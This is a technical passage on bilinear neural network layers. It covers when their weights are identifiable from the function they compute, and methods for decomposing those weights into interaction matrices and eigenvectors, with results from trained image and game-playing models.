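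S = Σₖ pₖ ⊗ ½(wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ).

The two-output example shows that this matters. Its array T passes Kruskal's test, so it has only one decomposition. But the second output factors as

x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂),

and a single bilinear channel can compute this product. Let the channels be q₁ = x₁² and q₂ = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂).

First output: 2q₁ − q₂ = x₁² + x₂²

Second output: q₂ = x₁² − x₂²

The new layer computes the same function, but its channels are not a reordering or rescaling of x₁² and x₂². This is consistent with Kruskal's theorem, because the new layer has a different T with the same symmetric part. The second output therefore rules out rotating the two squares, but it determines the channels only if both branches must have the same weights.

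Such coincidences are rarer with more inputs. For example, the function determines the channels x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ if their readout columns are not proportional. A combination αx₁x₂ + βx₃x₄ with both coefficients nonzero does not factor into two linear terms, because its symmetric matrix has rank 4 and the matrix of a bilinear channel has rank at most 2.

The same argument works for R channels if the readout columns are linearly independent and the 2R rows of W and V are together linearly independent. Because the readout columns are independent, every channel of an equivalent layer with R channels must be a weighted sum of the old ones. A weighted sum of k old channels has a matrix of rank 2k, but a single channel's matrix has rank at most 2, so k must be 1. The new layer therefore has the same channels, up to order and scale. Their factors are also the same up to order and scale, because a product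 of linear terms factors in only one way. At width 512, the function determines the channels in this sense for almost all layers with up to 256 channels, an eighth of the number in our example.

Kruskal's theorem can't extend this range. We could write each symmetrised term as two rank-one terms, p ⊗ w ⊗ v and p ⊗ v ⊗ w, but then every readout column appears twice, so k_P is 1. With 2R terms, the theorem requires the k-ranks to sum to at least 4R + 2, but they sum to at most 1 + 2R + 2R = 4R + 1.

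### Squared activations

Networks that raise each channel to a fixed power are a closely related case. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) analyses when the function of such a network determines its weights. When the power is 2, each layer is a bilinear layer whose two branches have the same weights, and it corresponds to a CP decomposition in which two of the three vectors in each term are equal.

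One example from Usevich and colleagues has three inputs, two squared channels and two outputs. Its weights are unique, up to reordering and rescaling, if the readout is invertible and the two rows of W are linearly independent. With 512 inputs and outputs, their general condition guarantees generic uniqueness for up to 767 channels. This is the same limit as before because the condition also comes from Kruskal's theorem. A bound by Domanov and De Lathauwer for arrays with this symmetry raises the limit to 991. Usevich and colleagues mention stronger results that would allow 130,816 channels, but these require at least as many outputs as channels, and a Transformer's feed-forward block has fewer outputs than channels.

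We can't get around the restriction to equal branches by turning a bilinear layer into a squared one. A product is a difference of two squares, but in infinitely many ways:

x₁x₂ = ¼((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²) = ¼((2x₁ + x₂/2)² − (2x₁ − x₂/2)²).

Multiplying one branch of a bilinear layer by 2 and the other by ½ leaves the layer's output unchanged, but it gives different squares in the squared version. The squared version is therefore never unique, even if the bilinear layer is unique up to such rescaling.

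### A bound that covers 2,048 channels

Bilinear layers of realistic size with at least two outputs meet the conditions of two general theorems from algebraic geometry, although neither paper applies its theorem to such layers.

The first theorem comes from *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties* (Blomenhofer and Casarotti, 2023). It concerns sums of terms of a given type, where changing the axes turns each term into another of the same type. The terms of S have this property because changing the axes of the inputs or outputs changes only the vectors p, w and v in p ⊗ ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ).

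A small change to one channel's weights can move its term in 1,534 independent directions, 512 for each of the three vectors minus two for the rescalings that cancel out. The array S has 512 × 131,328 = 67,239,936 independent entries, one for each combination of an output and an unordered pair of inputs. If the directions of different channels are independent, then rescaling is the only small change to the weights that preserves the function.

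To show that these directions are independent, Blomenhofer and Casarotti add randomly chosen channels one at a time and count how many of each new channel's 1,534 directions the earlier channels already supply. This overlap starts at zero. Once it is positive, it must grow with every further channel until the directions fill the whole space. If it stopped growing earlier, the shared directions would be the same whichever channels we had chosen. They would then form a nonzero space of arrays that stays in place under every change of axes, and the only such space is the whole space.

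The overlap can therefore grow at most 1,534 times. Filling the space takes at least 67,239,936/1,534, or about 43,833 channels, so the overlap can't begin until there are about 42,299 channels.

Independent directions rule out gradual changes, but a second, quite different set of channels could still exist, as happens in similar problems. Massarenti and Mella (2022) point out in *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* that a typical sum of nine sixth powers of linear expressions in three variables can be written as such a sum in exactly two ways. They prove that a sum of m terms is generically unique if the directions are still independent with m + 1 terms, provided that a term's directions determine the term up to scale.

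Bilinear channels fail this last condition when the layer has one output, because the directions available to (wᵀx)(vᵀx) are the same for every pair of vectors that spans the same plane as w and v. This matches the earlier finding that a single output does not determine the channels. With two or more outputs, the channels meet the condition, because changing p adds multiples of the same product to other outputs, which reveals the product.

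Together, the two theorems give generic uniqueness for up to 42,298 channels at width 512. They concern complex weights, but Domanov and De Lathauwer explain how to reduce the real case to the complex one. For almost all choices of weights, the function of a bilinear layer with 2,048 channels at this width determines those channels up to order, scale and the swap of the two branches. At width 4,096, the same calculation gives uniqueness for up to about 2.8 million channels.

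The table compares how many channels each result covers when every input and output has 512 coordinates. The last column gives the number of channels beyond which the adjustable weights outnumber the entries to match, so infinitely many sets of channels compute the same function.

| Layer | Kruskal | Domanov and De Lathauwer | Blomenhofer and Casarotti, with Massarenti and Mella | Limit from counting weights |
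|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs for the two branches | 767 | 1,000 | 85,960 | 87,495 |
| One input, equal branches (squares) | 767 | 991 | 64,704 | 65,728 |
| One input, different branches (bilinear) | Does not apply | Does not apply | 42,298 | 43,833 |

A layer with 2,048 channels is far below all the limits in the last column. It has about 3.1 million weights, not counting the rescalings, and its function provides 67 million numbers to determine them. Biases in the two branches make little difference because, as Pearce and colleagues note, we can treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1.

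### Trained weights

A generic theorem does not guarantee anything about a particular layer, because training does not draw weights at random and can end at one of the exceptions. If two channels have proportional readout columns, terms can move between them without changing the layer's function. If a channel's readout column is zero, its rows in W and V can be anything. Usevich and colleagues prove more generally, for networks with power activations, that if a function needs only R channels, a layer with R + 1 channels can compute it in infinitely many ways.

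A layer can also be close to an exception. Suppose the two outputs are x₁² + x₂² and 0.01(x₁² − x₂²). Rotating the two squared directions by 45 degrees gives channels that reproduce the first output exactly but not the second. If we set the second output to zero, the error is at most 1% of the first output. In a trained network, an error that small might not noticeably affect the loss. The theorems rule out other channels that compute the same function exactly, but they don't limit how closely other channels can approximate it.

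Uniqueness also doesn't provide a way to find the channels. Usevich and colleagues point out that standard algorithms can recover the weights in polynomial time within the range of their Kruskal-type condition. Blomenhofer and Casarotti's argument shows that there is only one answer but doesn't construct it. Anyone with the trained weights can read off the channels, and by the theorem, an equivalent layer of the same size would almost always have the same ones.

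### Deeper networks and activation functions

In a deep network we usually want to preserve the output of the whole network, and a hidden layer may then have more freedom than it has alone. Usevich and colleagues prove that a deep network with power activations has only finitely many equivalent sets of weights, apart from reordering and rescaling, if this holds for each pair of successive weight matrices. (For the later pairs, the number of inputs counts as the smallest width so far.) They conjecture that the weights are generically unique, but they also give an exception with the outputs

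(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

One network computes x₁² and x₂², takes their sum and difference, and squares both. Another starts with the rotated channels (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)². Half their sum is x₁² + x₂² and half their difference is 2x₁x₂. Squaring these and subtracting gives the second output, because

(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)².

The second layer of squares thus makes the rotation possible again, even though each pair of successive weight matrices is unique when considered alone. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives uniqueness for deep polynomial networks from a conjecture about when polynomials are linearly independent. The conjecture is open in general, but some cases have been proved, including one that covers networks with a single channel in each hidden layer.

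None of the tensor results apply to SwiGLU, because its output is not a polynomial in x. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* reports that in ungated ReLU networks with one hidden layer, reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries unless two channels switch on and off along the same boundary. Deeper ReLU networks can have other symmetries. SwiGLU layers also have exceptions, such as the pairs of channels described earlier that together act as one bilinear channel.

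## How to decompose the weights of a bilinear layer

We can read a bilinear layer's channels from its weights, but the channels are not always the clearest description of what the layer computes. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so we can collect each output's weights in a symmetric matrix and study it with ordinary linear algebra, without running the network on any data.

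### One channel as a matrix

As we saw, a channel (wᵀx)(vᵀx) equals xᵀ(wvᵀ)x, so the product xᵢxⱼ has the weight wᵢvⱼ. The same product also appears as xⱼxᵢ, with weight wⱼvᵢ. Only the sum of these two weights matters, so we can replace both by their average. The result is the channel's interaction matrix,

Q = ½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ).

Take w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that the channel is x₁x₂. The matrix wvᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and it splits into two parts:

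Symmetric part: rows (0, ½) and (½, 0)

Antisymmetric part: rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0)

The antisymmetric part contributes ½x₁x₂ − ½x₂x₁ = 0, and its contribution is zero for any other w and v too.

A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. These are directions that the matrix only stretches, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. In our example, they are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −½, which gives

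x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Neither eigenvector is w or v. To find the eigenvectors of any channel, first rescale w and v to the same length, multiplying one and dividing the other by the same number so that Q stays the same. Multiplying out then gives

Q(w + v) = ½(w·v + |w||v|)(w + v)

Q(w − v) = ½(w·v − |w||v|)(w − v).

Two of the eigenvalues are therefore (w·v ± |w||v|)/2, and the rest are zero. The eigenvectors for these two lie halfway between w and v and halfway between w and −v. They line up with w and v themselves only if w and v are parallel, and then the channel is a single square. If w and v are perpendicular, the two eigenvalues have the same size and opposite signs.

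### The bilinear tensor and a chosen output

With a readout, each output a has its own interaction matrix Qₐ, the sum of the channels' matrices weighted by row a of P. Stacking these matrices gives the bilinear tensor, the symmetrised array S that the layer's function determines. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed studying networks through a version of this tensor that is not symmetrised and does not include the readout.

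We don't have to study the outputs one at a time. For any output direction u, the weighted sum uᵀy of the outputs equals xᵀQx with

Q = Σₐ uₐQₐ = ½(WᵀDV + VᵀDW), where D = diag(Pᵀu).

For example, to find out why a classifier prefers one class to another, we can let u be the difference between the two classes' output directions. This is the same as subtracting one class's interaction matrix from the other's, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*.

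The second form of Q uses the weight matrices directly, so we never have to store the tensor. The tensor has 134 million entries at width 512, which is manageable, but 69 billion at width 4,096.

Each output direction has its own eigenvectors. Suppose that a layer has the outputs y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁² − x₂².

| Chosen output | Sum of squares from the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| y₁ | ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)² |
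| y₂ | x₁² − x₂² |
| 0.8y₁ + 0.6y₂ | ⅕(2x₁ + x₂)² − ⅕(x₁ − 2x₂)² |

The two eigenvectors in each row are at right angles to each other, but not to those in other rows. The layer as a whole therefore has no single set of eigenvectors.

### Biases as a constant input

If the branches have biases b and c, a channel equals (wᵀx + b)(vᵀx + c). If we treat the biases as weights on an extra input that always equals 1, as before, the interaction matrix gains one row and one column. For (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 2), it has the rows

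(0, ½, 1), (½, 0, ½) and (1, ½, 2).

The last row and column hold half the coefficients of the linear terms 2x₁ and x₂, and the corner holds the constant 2. Biases therefore do more in a bilinear layer than in an ungated one, where they only shift the channels' inputs. Without them, the layer has no linear terms and gives the same output for x and −x. Pearce and colleagues found that this limitation mattered in some toy tasks but not in their realistic ones.

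### Known input and output features

Suppose that we already know which directions f₁, f₂, … in the input represent features, and that x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … with strengths zᵢ. Then

xᵀQx = Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ(fᵢᵀQfⱼ).

The number fᵢᵀQfⱼ measures how strongly features i and j together affect the chosen output. The features needn't be at right angles. For example, with Q from the channel x₁x₂ and the features f₁ = (1, 1) and f₂ = (1, 0), this number is 1 for f₁ with itself, ½ for f₁ with f₂ and 0 for f₂ with itself. An input x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ = (z₁ + z₂, z₁) then gives the output z₁² + z₁z₂, which equals x₁x₂.

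Sharkey had already shown that bilinear layers combine features in pairs like this. He argued that this makes the layers easier to analyse, because the effect of one feature is a sum of its separate interactions with the others. In a layer with an activation function, that effect can depend on all the other features at once. He also wrote out the bilinear layer of a one-layer Transformer as a sum. Each branch can receive a word's vector directly or through an attention head, and the sum has one term for every pair of these routes.

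The features usually come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one for the layer's input and one for its output. For output features, Pearce and colleagues use the encoder directions of the output SAE as u and apply the SAE's activation function afterwards. Their main example is a language model of width 512, with dictionaries that each have 2,048 features, 30 of which are active at a time. About 2.1 million pairs of input features could contribute to an output feature, but only 465 of them are active for any one input.

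The formula is exact, but an SAE only approximately reconstructs x. If the reconstruction leaves an error e, the layer also computes interactions between e and the features, and between e and itself. The features also depend on the SAE's training data, so this method requires more than the model's weights.

### Known outputs

If we know only which output direction u is interesting, we can build Q and compute its eigenvectors. With eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors qᵢ of length 1,

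uᵀy = Σᵢ λᵢ(qᵢᵀx)².

No term multiplies different eigenvectors together, so each term contributes separately. The decomposition needs no data, and the full sum is exact. In a shallow classifier, u can be the direction that the network uses as evidence for a class. In a deeper model, Pearce and colleagues take u from an SAE, so the choice of output depends on data.

Keeping only the k terms whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values gives the best k-term approximation to Q, measured by the squared error in its entries. This may not give the best approximation to the output on real inputs, because a term with a large eigenvalue contributes little if qᵢᵀx is always small. For one set of pictures, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) therefore ranks eigenvectors by their average contribution.

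If a set of directions spans the output space, their interaction matrices determine the whole tensor. At width 512, however, this takes 512 directions with 512 eigenvectors each, or 262,144 vectors, while the layer has only 2,048 channels. The decomposition is useful mainly when a few eigenvectors account for most of an output.

### Neither inputs nor outputs known

When no features are known, Pearce and colleagues use a higher-order singular value decomposition. They write each output's interaction matrix as one long row, stack the rows, and apply the ordinary singular value decomposition. This gives orthogonal output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, ordered by the total size of their weights. We can then split those matrices into eigenvectors.

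For example, take the outputs y₁ = 3x₁² + x₂² and y₂ = x₁² + 3x₂². The rows are (3, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 3), and the decomposition returns the directions of y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂, with singular values 4 and 2:

y₁ + y₂ = 4(x₁² + x₂²)

y₁ − y₂ = 2(x₁² − x₂²)

This describes the layer correctly, but it does not recover the channels x₁² and x₂² as separate terms, because their readout columns, (3, 1) and (1, 3), are not orthogonal. The eigenvectors of the first new output are also not unique, since x₁² + x₂² has the same form in all rotated coordinates.

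At width 512 the stacked matrix has 512 rows and 262,144 columns. We can again avoid storing it, because the decomposition needs only the dot products between its rows. These follow from the readout and from the dot products between the channels' interaction matrices, which for channels k and l are

½((wₖ·wₗ)(vₖ·vₗ) + (wₖ·vₗ)(vₖ·wₗ)).

### Several bilinear layers in a row

For a network made only of bilinear layers, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg start with an output direction and decompose the last layer. Each eigenvector is a direction in the output of the layer before, so they use it as the next u and decompose that layer too. With two layers, the result is

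Σᵢ λᵢ(Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(sᵢⱼᵀx)²)²,

where the sᵢⱼ are the eigenvectors that the first layer gives for the last layer's eigenvector i, and the μᵢⱼ are their eigenvalues. The calculation forms a tree in which two input directions interact only where their branches meet.

The tree grows exponentially with the number of layers. At width 300, which Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used for their image models, one output direction leads to 90,000 input vectors with two layers and 27 million with three. At width 512 with six layers, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. They consider the full tree impractical for large models, and it does not cover attention.

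Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoid the tree by finding one set of directions for each hidden vector, shared by all outputs. Their algorithm, ODT, has three steps:

1. Starting at the input, it rewrites each layer's tensor so that the rows, one for each of the layer's outputs, have length 1 and are at right angles. It moves the leftover matrix into the next layer.
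2. Starting at the output, it computes how much each direction in each hidden vector contributes to the network's final outputs, and finds the eigenvectors of that matrix.
3. It removes the directions that contribute least.

A layer can look complicated on its own even if the rest of the network uses only a few of its directions. ODT accounts for the rest of the network, and in a three-layer image classifier it found far fewer important directions than decomposing each layer separately did. Its error bound covers the network's combined tensor, but Dooms and colleagues have not derived a bound on the loss.

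The table compares the methods for layers with d inputs, d outputs and n channels, where n is at least d. The compute estimates leave out constant factors.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in features | Weights, m input features (m at least d) and an output feature | An m × m table of interactions | nd² + m²d operations per output feature |
| Eigendecomposition | Weights and an output direction | Up to d input directions with eigenvalues | nd² operations per output direction |
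| Higher-order singular value decomposition | Weights | Up to d output directions, each with an interaction matrix | d⁴ operations with the full tensor |
| Layer-by-layer tree | Weights of L layers and an output direction | Up to dᴸ input directions | Grows as dᴸ |
| ODT | Weights of L layers | One ordered set of directions for each hidden vector | Ld⁴ operations and d³ numbers in memory |

### Fixed channels and free coordinates

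These methods can change coordinates freely and remain exact because they work with the layer's tensor, which doesn't have to keep the form P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)). Our earlier proof that rotations can't pass through an elementwise product applies only to layers that must keep that form.

Suppose a layer has the channels x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. Rotating its hidden vector by 45 degrees makes the first coordinate (x₁x₂ − x₃x₄)/√2. As we saw, no single channel can compute this coordinate, but it still has an interaction matrix, which is the difference between the two original channels' matrices, divided by √2.

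This always works, because a weighted sum of quadratic functions is again quadratic. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) call this property basis independence in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. The drawback is that a general tensor needs many more numbers than three matrices. ODT has this drawback when it rotates hidden vectors, because the rewritten layers are no longer elementwise products.

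A privileged basis therefore doesn't by itself prevent this kind of analysis. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg write that activation functions make the channels a privileged basis, and that this prevents us from changing to a basis of features. The channels of a bilinear layer are also privileged, in the sense that the architecture blocks rotations, but unlike with activation functions, sums of the channels have a simple form.

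### Why SwiGLU has no interaction matrix

A SwiGLU channel equals (wᵀx)(vᵀx)/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g = vᵀx. We can still write an output as xᵀQ(x)x, but each channel's weight in Q(x) includes the factor 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which changes with the input. No fixed matrix can replace Q(x), because doubling the input would then always multiply the output by 4. If wᵀx and vᵀx both equal 1, the channel is 0.73, and doubling the input raises it to 3.52 rather than 4 × 0.73 = 2.92.

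Stacking the three weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer also produces a three-way array, but *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that this array doesn't describe what the layer computes. One of its indices only shows which matrix an entry came from. ReGLU is closer to the bilinear case because, as *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) explains, its function is piecewise quadratic. A single interaction matrix is exact for all inputs that open the same gates, but each set of open gates has a different matrix.

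We can still approximate such layers with a quadratic function. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives the one with the smallest mean squared error, assuming normally distributed inputs with a known mean and covariance. Both branches are then also normally distributed, which reduces the averages in the calculation to integrals over one variable. We can decompose the quadratic function's interaction matrix as before.

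As an example, suppose that the linear branch u and the gate input g of a SwiGLU channel are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best quadratic approximation is about

u·Swish(g) ≈ 0.21u + 0.5ug,

which explains about 82% of the channel's variance. For a whole network the figure can be higher. Belrose and Rigg report over 95% for a small ungated ReLU classifier of handwritten digits. For that classifier the exact quadratic solution with realistic inputs was too expensive, so they started from a simpler input distribution and adjusted the approximation by training it.

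The other option is to change the model. Pearce and colleagues converted a SwiGLU model to a bilinear one by fine-tuning it, although *Tensor Methods for Language Models* concludes that bilinear layers require training from scratch. During fine-tuning, they gradually lowered β in the gate function z/(1 + e⁻ᵝᶻ) from 1, which is Swish, to 0, which gives z/2. An exact decomposition is then possible, although it describes the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

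### What eigenvectors can hide

Eigenvectors of an interaction matrix are always at right angles, but features need not be. Suppose that an output responds to two features, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and equals (f₁ᵀx)² + (f₂ᵀx)². The eigenvectors are

(3, 1)/√10, with eigenvalue 1.8

(1, −3)/√10, with eigenvalue 0.2.

The first eigenvector lies halfway between the two features, and the second points along their difference, so each feature is split across both. If we keep only the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, the two features look like one. At width 512 there are at most 512 eigenvectors, so if an output depends on more than 512 features, they can't each have their own eigenvector.

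Another problem is that a term λ(qᵀx)² has the same value whether qᵀx is 3 or −3. With q = (1, −1)/√2, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give λ/2, while (1, 1) gives 0. If the two inputs represent unrelated properties, the eigenvector is polysemantic, because it responds to either one but not to both together. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched strokes with different slants.

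They expect more such mixtures in language models, where only a few of the many possible features are present at once. They illustrate this with hypothetical images in which each digit occupies only one quadrant. A single eigenvector could contain a separate pattern for each quadrant, and these would hardly interfere because they never occur together.

Eigenvectors also depend on how we scale the inputs. Merging normalisation gains γ into W and V turns Q into diag(γ) Q diag(γ), whose eigenvectors usually aren't just rescaled versions of the old ones. Similarly, changing the constant input for biases from 1 to 10 and dividing the biases by 10 leaves the function unchanged but generally alters the eigenvectors. The decomposition is exact whichever scaling we choose, so we can't use exactness alone to decide which directions are meaningful.

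### Dictionaries without right angles

Pearce and colleagues suggest applying dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself, to write the interaction matrices as sums of a few terms from a large shared dictionary whose directions need not be at right angles. Sharing matters because we can't tell from the single matrix in the example with f₁ and f₂ whether the layer uses those features or the eigenvectors. If other outputs used f₁ without f₂, a shared dictionary with separate entries for the two could describe the matrices with fewer terms.

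Bilinear autoencoders apply a similar idea to a model's activations. Each unit computes a product (lᵀx)(rᵀx), and the decoder reuses the encoder's weights to reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ instead of x. At width 1,024 this matrix has about a million entries. Dooms and Gauderis avoid constructing it by calculating the reconstruction error from dot products between the units' weights. The time this takes grows with the square of the number of units, and the memory grows linearly.

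*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of dictionary entry. An atomic entry is a single square (wᵀx)². A composite entry is a weighted sum of a few squares from a shared set, so it can represent a feature that occupies several dimensions, such as a circle. An entry of the third kind can be any quadratic function. These entries reconstruct activations best but are the hardest to interpret.

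These autoencoders can be used to analyse SwiGLU models, and Dooms and colleagues trained them on Qwen 3.5. However, the autoencoders need data, and they describe the vectors inside a model rather than the computation of its gated layers. They also can't distinguish x from −x, because both give the same xxᵀ. This helps if a model uses both directions for one concept, but loses information if the sign carries meaning.

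Dropping the requirement that directions be orthogonal doesn't give a unique dictionary either. When Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, the individual entries of two dictionaries agreed by 15 to 50%, while the spaces spanned by the whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. They suggest choosing the most interpretable decomposition among those with similar reconstruction error, rather than looking for the true one.

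## What weight decomposition has found in trained bilinear models

An exact decomposition can still be impossible to interpret, and the algebra doesn't determine how many eigenvectors a trained layer uses. Both questions need experiments, and researchers have mostly had to train their own bilinear models to run them, so most of the models are small.

### Digits and clothing

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg started with MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. In their classifier, a matrix E turns the picture x into a vector of 300 numbers, which goes through a bilinear layer with 300 channels. A final matrix then computes a score for each of the ten digits. Each score has its own interaction matrix, with up to 300 eigenvectors. We can draw an eigenvector q as a picture, because qᵀ(Ex) = (Eᵀq)ᵀx and Eᵀq has one entry for each pixel.

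Many of the main eigenvectors are recognisable. Those for 0, 2, 3 and 6 resemble the whole digit, while those for 4 and 5 emphasise parts of it. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, they pick out details such as the gap between the legs of trousers. In a later digit classifier of width 512, Pearce and colleagues found that the two largest positive eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its top stroke in different positions, and the next two to its lower part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but generally respond to signs that the digit is not a 5, such as an upward curve where the top stroke should be.

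However, a single eigenvector can be misleading. For the digit 1 in the smaller classifier, the three pictures that most strongly activate the largest positive eigenvector are all 4s. The largest negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the picture, so it probably cancels this mistake.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg then kept only the ten eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues for each digit, or 100 out of 3,000 in total, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The loss of accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more eigenvectors. MNIST is an easy test, though, since even linear models do well on it.

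The eigenvectors are also similar across training runs. In Pearce and colleagues' classifiers, the top eigenvectors for the same digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, with higher values in larger models. Some similarity is expected because all the runs used the same pictures, but in the ungated image networks of Brown and colleagues, channels matched poorly between runs. One reason for the difference may be that eigenvectors depend only on the function a layer computes, not on how training divides that function among channels.

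Pearce and colleagues also tried the higher-order singular value decomposition, which doesn't require choosing an output first. The most important output direction roughly separates digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, especially 5. They didn't find these directions much easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for single digits.

### Noise during training

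The recognisable pictures depend on regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Without it, the eigenvectors look noisy and have large entries near the edges of the picture, where pixels are rarely active.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg added random noise to the input of every layer during training. This removed the large entries at the edges of the eigenvectors and raised accuracy on new images from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, made the eigenvectors smoother but lowered accuracy. Using both methods gave the same accuracy as using neither. Two classifiers can therefore be equally accurate even when one has much more readable eigenvectors.

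The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. In their main text, Pearce and colleagues write that more input noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, meaning that fewer eigenvalues matter. But in an appendix, they measured this number by squaring the sum of the absolute eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which gives 2 for the eigenvalues (1, 1, 0, 0) and about 1.6 for (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). By this measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduced it. The measurement seems more reliable than the statement in the main text, so noise apparently makes each eigenvector cleaner but spreads the computation over more of them.

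Other common methods helped less. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, had little effect. Shifting the pictures by up to seven pixels produced several eigenvectors that detect the same pattern in different places, but didn't remove the artefacts at the edges.

### Recovering a hidden rule

Nobody knows exactly how a digit classifier should work, so it is hard to judge whether a picture of an eigenvector explains one correctly. Pearce and colleagues therefore used a task with a known labelling rule, taken from a public interpretability challenge. A picture gets the label "true" if it is similar to one particular picture of a 1 or to that same picture with light and dark exchanged. Earlier researchers had worked out the rule from the challenge's original network, but they needed the training data and a hint.

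Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. The other eigenvalues were close to zero.

A small example shows why one eigenvector is enough. Suppose the target has four pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0), and q = (1, 1, −1, −1).

| Picture | Pixels | qᵀx | (qᵀx)² |
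|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Its negative | (0, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | 4 |
| Half of each | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The square treats the target and its negative alike, as the rule requires. The network also needs a similarity threshold, and Pearce and colleagues found that biases helped it learn one. Without biases, it fitted patterns that didn't carry over well to new pictures.

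This is good evidence that the method can find a rule without anyone specifying what to look for. But this rule is almost ideal for the method, because a single squared term can compute it. The method also doesn't apply to the challenge's original network, which isn't bilinear.

### Changing the input on purpose

If the eigenvectors determine the classifier's decisions, we should be able to use them to make it misclassify images. Pearce and colleagues constructed patterns from the weights alone, without running the network. Adding one of these patterns to an image of a digit makes the network classify it as a different digit.

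Pearce and colleagues couldn't simply add an eigenvector to the input, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. Suppose two of them are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Adding (1, 0) to the input raises its dot product with the first by 1, but also raises its dot product with the second by 0.8. Adding (1, −1.33) instead raises the first dot product by 1 and leaves the second almost unchanged. They calculated patterns of this second kind for the ten largest positive eigenvectors.

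The pattern for the digit 3 does not look like a 3, but it reduced accuracy much more than the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and the network more often mistook other digits for a 3. In a classifier trained without noise, a pattern also worked when it covered only edge pixels that are active in less than 1% of pictures, so the artefacts near the edges affect what the classifier does.

### Deeper image networks

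With two bilinear layers, the eigenvectors of the second layer serve as outputs for the first. In a two-layer digit classifier, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg usually found one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer for each digit. For the digit 6, the positive part responds to sharp lines specific to a 6, while the negative part responds to vague shapes like a 6. They suggest, but did not test, that this helps to reject near misses, because a shape that only roughly resembles a 6 would activate the negative part but not the positive one.

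Dooms and colleagues then trained a network with three bilinear layers of width 256 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. It reached about 85% accuracy, compared with 23% for a linear model. After applying their ODT algorithm to the network, they could remove about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss.

The table shows an effective number of dimensions, which counts weak directions only in part, for the four hidden vectors.

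| Hidden vector | Each layer decomposed separately | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| After layer 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| After layer 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

About 90% of the size of the first two layers' tensors comes from interactions with the constant input that represents the biases. These interactions are linear, so the first two layers mostly add up patterns from the previous layer. Products of two varying inputs matter more in the last layer. The network needs these products, since a linear model performs badly.

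### A game-playing network

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) applies the same approach to networks that learn to play simple video games. These networks use convolutions, which apply the same weights to every small patch of the screen, so an eigenvector becomes a filter that slides over the screen. In four games, the bilinear networks performed about as well as similar ReLU networks, and sometimes better.

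In one game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. Oozeer and colleagues kept only the largest eigenvector for each action in the last bilinear layer. The mouse still solved nearly all the mazes, even though the action scores combine many channels and their interaction matrices have many sizeable eigenvalues.

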